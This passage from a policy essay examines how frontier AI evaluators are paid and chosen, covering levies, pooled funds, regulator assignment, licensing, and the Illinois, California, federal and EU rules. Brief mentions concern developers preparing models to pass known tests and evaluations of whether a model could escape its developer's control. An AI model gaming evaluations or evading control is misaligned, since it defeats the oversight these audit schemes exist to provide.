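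A proper study would collect many evaluations, have raters who don't know who funded each one score how favorable it is, and compare evaluations of the same type. The drug industry reviewers did something similar with 75 papers on medicines, but it would be hard to find enough AI evaluations. Suppose, for illustration, that unpaid evaluators report something unfavorable in half of their assessments and paid ones in only a quarter, which would be a very large difference. A researcher would need about 58 assessments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. Even the 22 risk assessments on METR's homepage fall far short of that, and the study would have to separate them by type.

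A smaller experiment is possible now. Several evaluators could independently review the same risk report, with the same access, and publish before reading one another's conclusions. Three or four reviews would be too few to prove anything about funding in general, but they would show whether one evaluator judged the same evidence much more generously than the others.

### Findings that never appear

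All of these cases are public, so they don't show how often evaluators hold back or lose a finding. Such gaps can greatly distort the public record. In another invented example, two equally candid evaluators each complete 20 assessments, 8 of them unfavorable to the developer. The first can publish whatever it likes, but the second needs permission. Developers approve all 12 of the second evaluator's favorable reports but only 2 of its unfavorable ones, so only 2 of its 14 approved reports are unfavorable.

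| | Assessments published | Unfavorable | Share that readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to publish | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Needs permission | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Readers could conclude that an evaluator whose contracts restrict publication is far more lenient than one that is free to publish, even if the contracts account for the whole difference. They would see the same figures if the first evaluator were also free to publish but chose to withhold its worst findings. Because Apollo's and METR's terms have both varied, readers can't tell from the public record whether an evaluator withheld unfavorable findings by choice or because of its contract.

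Fees could add to the problem in a way that is even harder to observe, because a developer that expects bad news might not buy the evaluation, and then there is no finding to suppress. Free evaluators have a similar gap. METR, for example, needs an invitation to examine an unreleased model. A government can also stop its own evaluator from publishing, as the Trump administration reportedly did in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI appear most often in the record partly because they let outsiders evaluate their models. Judging them worse than a company with a blank record because of their published faults would punish that openness.

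Evaluators could reduce this problem without revealing confidential information by publishing annual counts of the assessments they started, the assessments they finished, the public reports that resulted, and the reports that developers blocked or substantially redacted. If the evaluator in the example had disclosed that developers had blocked 6 of its 20 reports, readers would have known that the 14% figure was unreliable. Clients would have to agree to such counts in advance, and an evaluator with only two clients might reveal which one had blocked a report. Pooling counts across several evaluators would avoid identifying the client.

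## Can developers pay without choosing their evaluator?

Reformers want developers to keep paying for evaluations but let someone else make some or all of the decisions a client would normally make, such as which evaluator to hire and whether to renew the contract. They have proposed levies, pooled funds, assignment by a regulator, and limits on how long evaluators can serve and what else they can sell. The audit laws passed in 2026 mostly leave the choice of evaluator to the developer.

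### What the American audit levy pays for

Since the Enron scandal, companies listed on American stock exchanges have paid a compulsory levy to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that Congress created to supervise auditors. Each company above a minimum size pays a share based on its market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget. The inspectors' findings do not affect a company's share. If a similar AI levy raised $50 million a year, a developer that accounted for 40% of the industry's value would owe $20 million regardless of what evaluators reported about it.

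But the levy pays only for supervision. Each listed company still chooses its own auditor, through a committee of its directors, and pays the bill. The PCAOB inspects a sample of audits, so an auditor tempted to please its client has to worry about an inspector the client can't dismiss. A similar levy for AI would pay people to check evaluators' work, but it would not change who hires Apollo or Accenture.

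*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends a supervisor for AI auditors. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than the government does, but the government would have the final say over its standards. It could take away an auditor's accreditation, and it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match. To keep one government from capturing it, several governments could appoint and remove board members. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. That last safeguard matters because staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch AI co-wrote the paper, and the new body might supervise those organizations.

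### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie would also take the choice of evaluator away from developers. They propose an AI Assessment Fund that selects and pays the assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to the fund. When they wrote in 2025, top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compared this with the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. Five contributors would bring in $50 million to $250 million a year, at least three times what METR received in 2024.

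Charging developers a percentage of their capital spending lets the fund grow with the industry without new negotiations. But a developer that rents its computers may have much lower capital spending than one that builds data centers, and so pay less, even if their models are equally dangerous. Total spending on computing, rented or owned, would be a fairer basis.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, partly because competitors who pool money can face antitrust problems. The nonprofit would set minimum standards for assessors, give them a protected way to report interference, and punish companies that retaliate. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members and provide the initial money. The Forum is a practical choice because it already works with the companies, but it is also their own industry body. If it helped write the eligibility rules,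 developers could influence which evaluators get work without choosing them directly.

Voluntary contributions also leave developers with some leverage. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million a year into a fund that supports ten evaluators equally, so each evaluator gets $5 million. If one developer stops paying because it is angry about a report, each evaluator gets $4 million. The evaluator that wrote the report loses much less than if that developer had been its main client, but the other nine also lose $1 million each for a report they had nothing to do with. They might resent the evaluator that wrote it, and the fund's managers might hesitate to assign that evaluator to a developer likely to react the same way. A compulsory levy would remove this threat.

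A voluntary fund would also struggle to punish retaliation. Its strongest penalty would probably be expulsion, which would free the developer from paying. If a developer refused to give access to the evaluator the fund picked, the fund could only publicize the refusal.

The industry already has a small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, as its administrator. The fund's advisory committee includes independent experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies. The fund mainly supports new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. It shows that rival developers will pay into a shared fund and let an outsider manage the money. We can infer little from it about whether they would let the people running such a fund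 choose their evaluators, because a grant to develop a better test doesn't threaten any particular company.

Anthropic's preference for "pooled or government sources", which CNBC quoted, does not settle who would choose the evaluator. If Anthropic still chose Accenture and a pool reimbursed it, Anthropic would no longer pay Accenture directly, but Accenture would still need Anthropic's approval to keep the work.

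The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes mixing funders without a central pool. Nonprofit auditors would take money from companies, governments and outside donors, so that each auditor could survive losing any one funder. Companies would hold no board seats. This needs no new institution, but each developer would still decide which auditors to support, so a strict auditor could end up with fewer corporate funders than a lenient one.

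Insurers could also fund evaluations. Brundage and colleagues point out that an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has reason to want accurate audits. They also suggest that insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of building more advanced models. Koivula and Tlaie worry that AI's risks could be too widespread for insurers to handle as they handle car accidents. Insurers might therefore pay to check whether a customer service model gives harmful advice, but be less willing to pay to test whether a model could escape its developer's control.

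### Assigning the evaluator

A regulator could assign each developer an evaluator and let the developer pay a fixed fee, directly or through a pool. Random assignment was part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution audits more honest, although nobody tested it separately from the other changes.

The benefit depends on how much freedom the developer keeps. Suppose six evaluators can do a job and one of them is known to be lenient:

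| Method | Chance that a developer looking for leniency gets the lenient evaluator |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses freely | 100% |
| The regulator draws three names and the developer picks one | 50% |
| The regulator draws one name | 17% |

Letting developers choose from a shortlist might be a reasonable compromise, because they sometimes have good reasons to reject an evaluator, such as poor security or a team that has just worked for a competitor. The regulator could also let a developer object to an evaluator on the list if the developer publishes its reasons. Without that condition, developers would tend to reject the strictest evaluators.

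Evaluators specialize, so the regulator would need a separate list for each subject. It would also have to make assignments well before a release.

Tenure limits, which cap how long an evaluator may work for the same developer, would be less useful with so few evaluators. If a developer has three suitable evaluators and each may serve for three years, an evaluator that leaves will be back six years later. Tenure limits also matter less if the regulator assigns evaluators, because the developer no longer controls renewal. They would then mainly keep evaluators from becoming too familiar with the developer. An evaluator in its last year might still hope to sell the developer consulting afterwards, so a tenure limit should come with a ban on other business between them for some time after the assignment ends.

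Brundage and colleagues favor a strict separation between auditing and other services, and want auditors to avoid depending too heavily on one client for income. In other fields, regulators often become concerned when a client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. If all clients paid equal fees, an evaluator would need at least ten to stay within 10% and seven to stay within 15%. Because there are so few leading developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. An evaluator could also stay under the limit by working for less advanced AI companies. Selling its monitoring product might help Apollo do this, provided the customers are not the developers it evaluates.

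The paper proposes looser rules for individuals than for firms. Lead auditors should not directly hold shares in the company they audit, but other team members could hold some if they disclose them. A recent employee of the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. This would preserve scarce expertise, but the subcontractor could end up making the important judgments, leaving the lead auditor in charge only in name. The paper suggests that the lead auditor sign the findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

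### AVERI's own money

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, is also the best-known campaigner for these changes. His think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), develops and promotes auditing standards. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. AVERI doesn't plan to become an auditor, although it runs pilot projects. In one with Google DeepMind, the evaluator could test a model without Google seeing the test prompts, according to MINT Research. Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder for a developer to prepare its model for the test, whoever pays.

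Unlike METR, AVERI accepts gifts from current employees of leading AI companies. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists several current and former employees among its donors, none of them executives. He told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but many of them probably own shares in companies that AVERI's standards would affect. The conflict of interest is milder than it would be for METR because AVERI doesn't publish verdicts on particular developers, though a weak standard could help all of them.

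No donor provides a majority of AVERI's money, but one could still provide, say, 45%. Brundage's list of donors gives no amounts. It includes Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and writes its own standards. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI led, recommends that governments buying AI require leading developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. Two of the paper's authors worked at the AI Underwriting Company. The recommendation may be sound, but the company would probably gain customers if governments followed it.

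AVERI hasn't settled on how to pay auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed levies, regulator-run pools, insurers and business customers as alternatives to payment by the developer, but recommended none because there was too little evidence. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of the year. By December, the most important new audit law in the US, which AVERI had endorsed, had instead confirmed that developers may pay their auditors directly.

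### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state's House 110–0 and its Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

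The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer it covers to "retain a third party" every year. The developer therefore chooses the auditor, and may pay it as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Apollo already follows the same payment rule, but an auditor paid this way can still hope that the developer will hire it again.

The law also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but it doesn't define the phrase. A narrow reading would cover shareholdings, which could stop Epoch AI, an investor in AI stocks, from auditing a developer whose shares it owns. A broad reading might also stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic, its partner in a joint business group. An ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't count, since the law allows it, but it's unclear whether free tokens or a large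 consulting contract would. Courts or the attorney general may have to decide.

The Illinois law doesn't limit an auditor's tenure, the share of its income that comes from one developer, or staff moves between the two. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor that seems likely to be critical before the report is finished. When an American listed company changes its financial auditor, it must publicly report the change and any recent disagreements with the old auditor. A similar rule in Illinois would make it easier to spot developers shopping for a lenient auditor.

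Illinois does much better on publication. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. Its report must describe any material departures from the law and any conflicts of interest among the auditors. The developer must publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. None of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators has a legal guarantee like this. But Illinois officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted copy, so no regulator can routinely check whether the redactions were fair.

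The audit also checks only whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. Since the developer writes the framework, a vague one could make the audit easier to pass. An auditor might correctly find that a company had followed its framework even if the framework wouldn't prevent a disaster.

### California, Congress and Europe

California decides who may call themselves qualified evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs). These are private bodies that the government licenses or designates to check AI developers against safety criteria. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) carries the final version, approved on September 9. The California Assembly's *SB 813* describes an earlier version, in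 which a state agency would designate auditors with demonstrated expertise, who could check whether a model complied with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard".

These laws mainly affect the supply of auditors. They could help a developer or its customers find a competent one, but neither seems to require a developer to buy an audit or to let the state assign an auditor. Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. A developer with good safety practices may want its competitors to face the same checks, so this support doesn't prove that the laws are weak. But it would be more impressive if the laws took away the developers' choice of evaluator.

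The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would go further if Congress passes it. As Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* explained, the bill would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit, and the very largest to also retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The department could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power could give an unfavorable finding much more force than a published report has, although the developer would still hire the evaluator.

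An earlier draft also had a better audit question than the Illinois law. Transformer reported that under this draft, the IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate for catastrophic risks and what the developer should do differently. An aide to Trahan said the introduced bill would require companies to carry out whatever the IVO considered necessary. If the final law included such a power, developers would have a much stronger reason to shop for a lenient IVO than under a law that requires only a report, because a strict one could order expensive changes.

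The bill could also delay audits. It would block state laws on third-party auditing, and several analysts noted that this could take effect before the federal system is ready. Illinois's audits could then stop while developers wait for the Commerce Department to license the first IVOs. Congress could avoid this by keeping state audit laws in force until the department has licensed enough IVOs.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives reluctant developers a reason not to search very hard. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign the Code and follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and Chinese companies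 among those that had not signed by January 2026.

Kahn reported that the Code also calls for free access for external evaluators of the riskiest models. This could make evaluators such as METR less dependent on developers' goodwill. If the Code clearly entitled every qualified evaluator to free access, a developer would find it harder to cut off one it disliked. But if the developer decides who qualifies, it can still withhold free access from a critic.

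| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Main protection for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | No financial interests; pay can't depend on results |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | State designation and a public registry |
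| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July | Developer; the largest must use a licensed IVO | Presumably the developer | Federal license |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, with a legal benefit | Developer | Not settled by the free-access rule | Evaluators must be external and independent |

The White House accord likewise leaves the choice of auditor to the company.

### Would licensing stop rubber-stamping?

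Fathom, a policy nonprofit, introduced the idea of IVOs in June 2025. It was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), and helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, sees government oversight as the safeguard against rubber-stamping. Under Fathom's plan, an evaluator that approved everything could lose its license.

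The earlier renewal example shows how much the threat of losing a license might achieve. Each client was worth $18 million and a harsh report cost the evaluator $4 million, so an evaluator with only two clients gained on average from softening the report unless exposure was certain. If exposure also meant losing the license and all future income, or $36 million, softening would lose money on average whenever the chance of exposure was above about 11% (4 divided by 36). For an evaluator with a single client, the threshold would be about 22%. Licensing could therefore make a big difference even if most lenient reports went unnoticed.

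Someone still has to notice the other 11%. If the licensing body repeats one audit in five and recognizes a softened report half the time, it would expose 10% of softened reports, just below what is needed for the evaluator with two clients. A body that only checks qualifications and reads paperwork would catch far fewer. Certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest when nobody repeated their measurements.

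The licensing body must also be willing to penalize evaluators. If only three evaluators can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, revoking one license removes a third of the supply and leaves developers waiting for their mandatory audits. Evaluators would know this, so the threat of losing a license would deter them less. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a one-year ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose.

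Licensing also leaves evaluators competing for the same clients, so a developer can still look for the most lenient one that meets the license's minimum standard. Adding licensees would ease the shortage but give developers more evaluators to choose from. If a regulator assigned the work, new licensees would add capacity without making it easier for developers to find a lenient one. Assignment would strengthen Fathom's plan, although developers might then stop supporting it.

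The staff shortage may be less of an obstacle than it appears. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate leading AI models. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. Ten audits of that size would take 20 person-years, and ten audits three times as large would take 60. A few hundred people could probably manage that if they put off some of their other work.

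The harder problem is finding enough people with the right specialty and no close ties to the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who already have many of the technical skills and may welcome the income. They think evaluators could soon do less demanding audits of most developers, but not the deepest audits, which would require access and methods that don't yet exist.

Evaluators may also turn down the most important work because they fear lawsuits. An evaluator's fee is far smaller than the losses a developer could claim if a critical report drove down its share price. The paper therefore recommends legal protection for evaluators that act in good faith and follow accepted practices. This would also stop developers from using the threat of a costly lawsuit to discourage evaluators from publishing unfavorable findings.

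A licensing body would be a new source of pressure on evaluators. The Commerce Department, which would license IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, also oversees the American center that in 2026 reportedly had to stop publishing its reports on leading models. If the department could revoke a license at will, an evaluator might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the administration. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate nonprofit with members appointed by several governments. This would reduce the risk but be much harder to set up, because the governments would first have to agree on what a good evaluation looks like.
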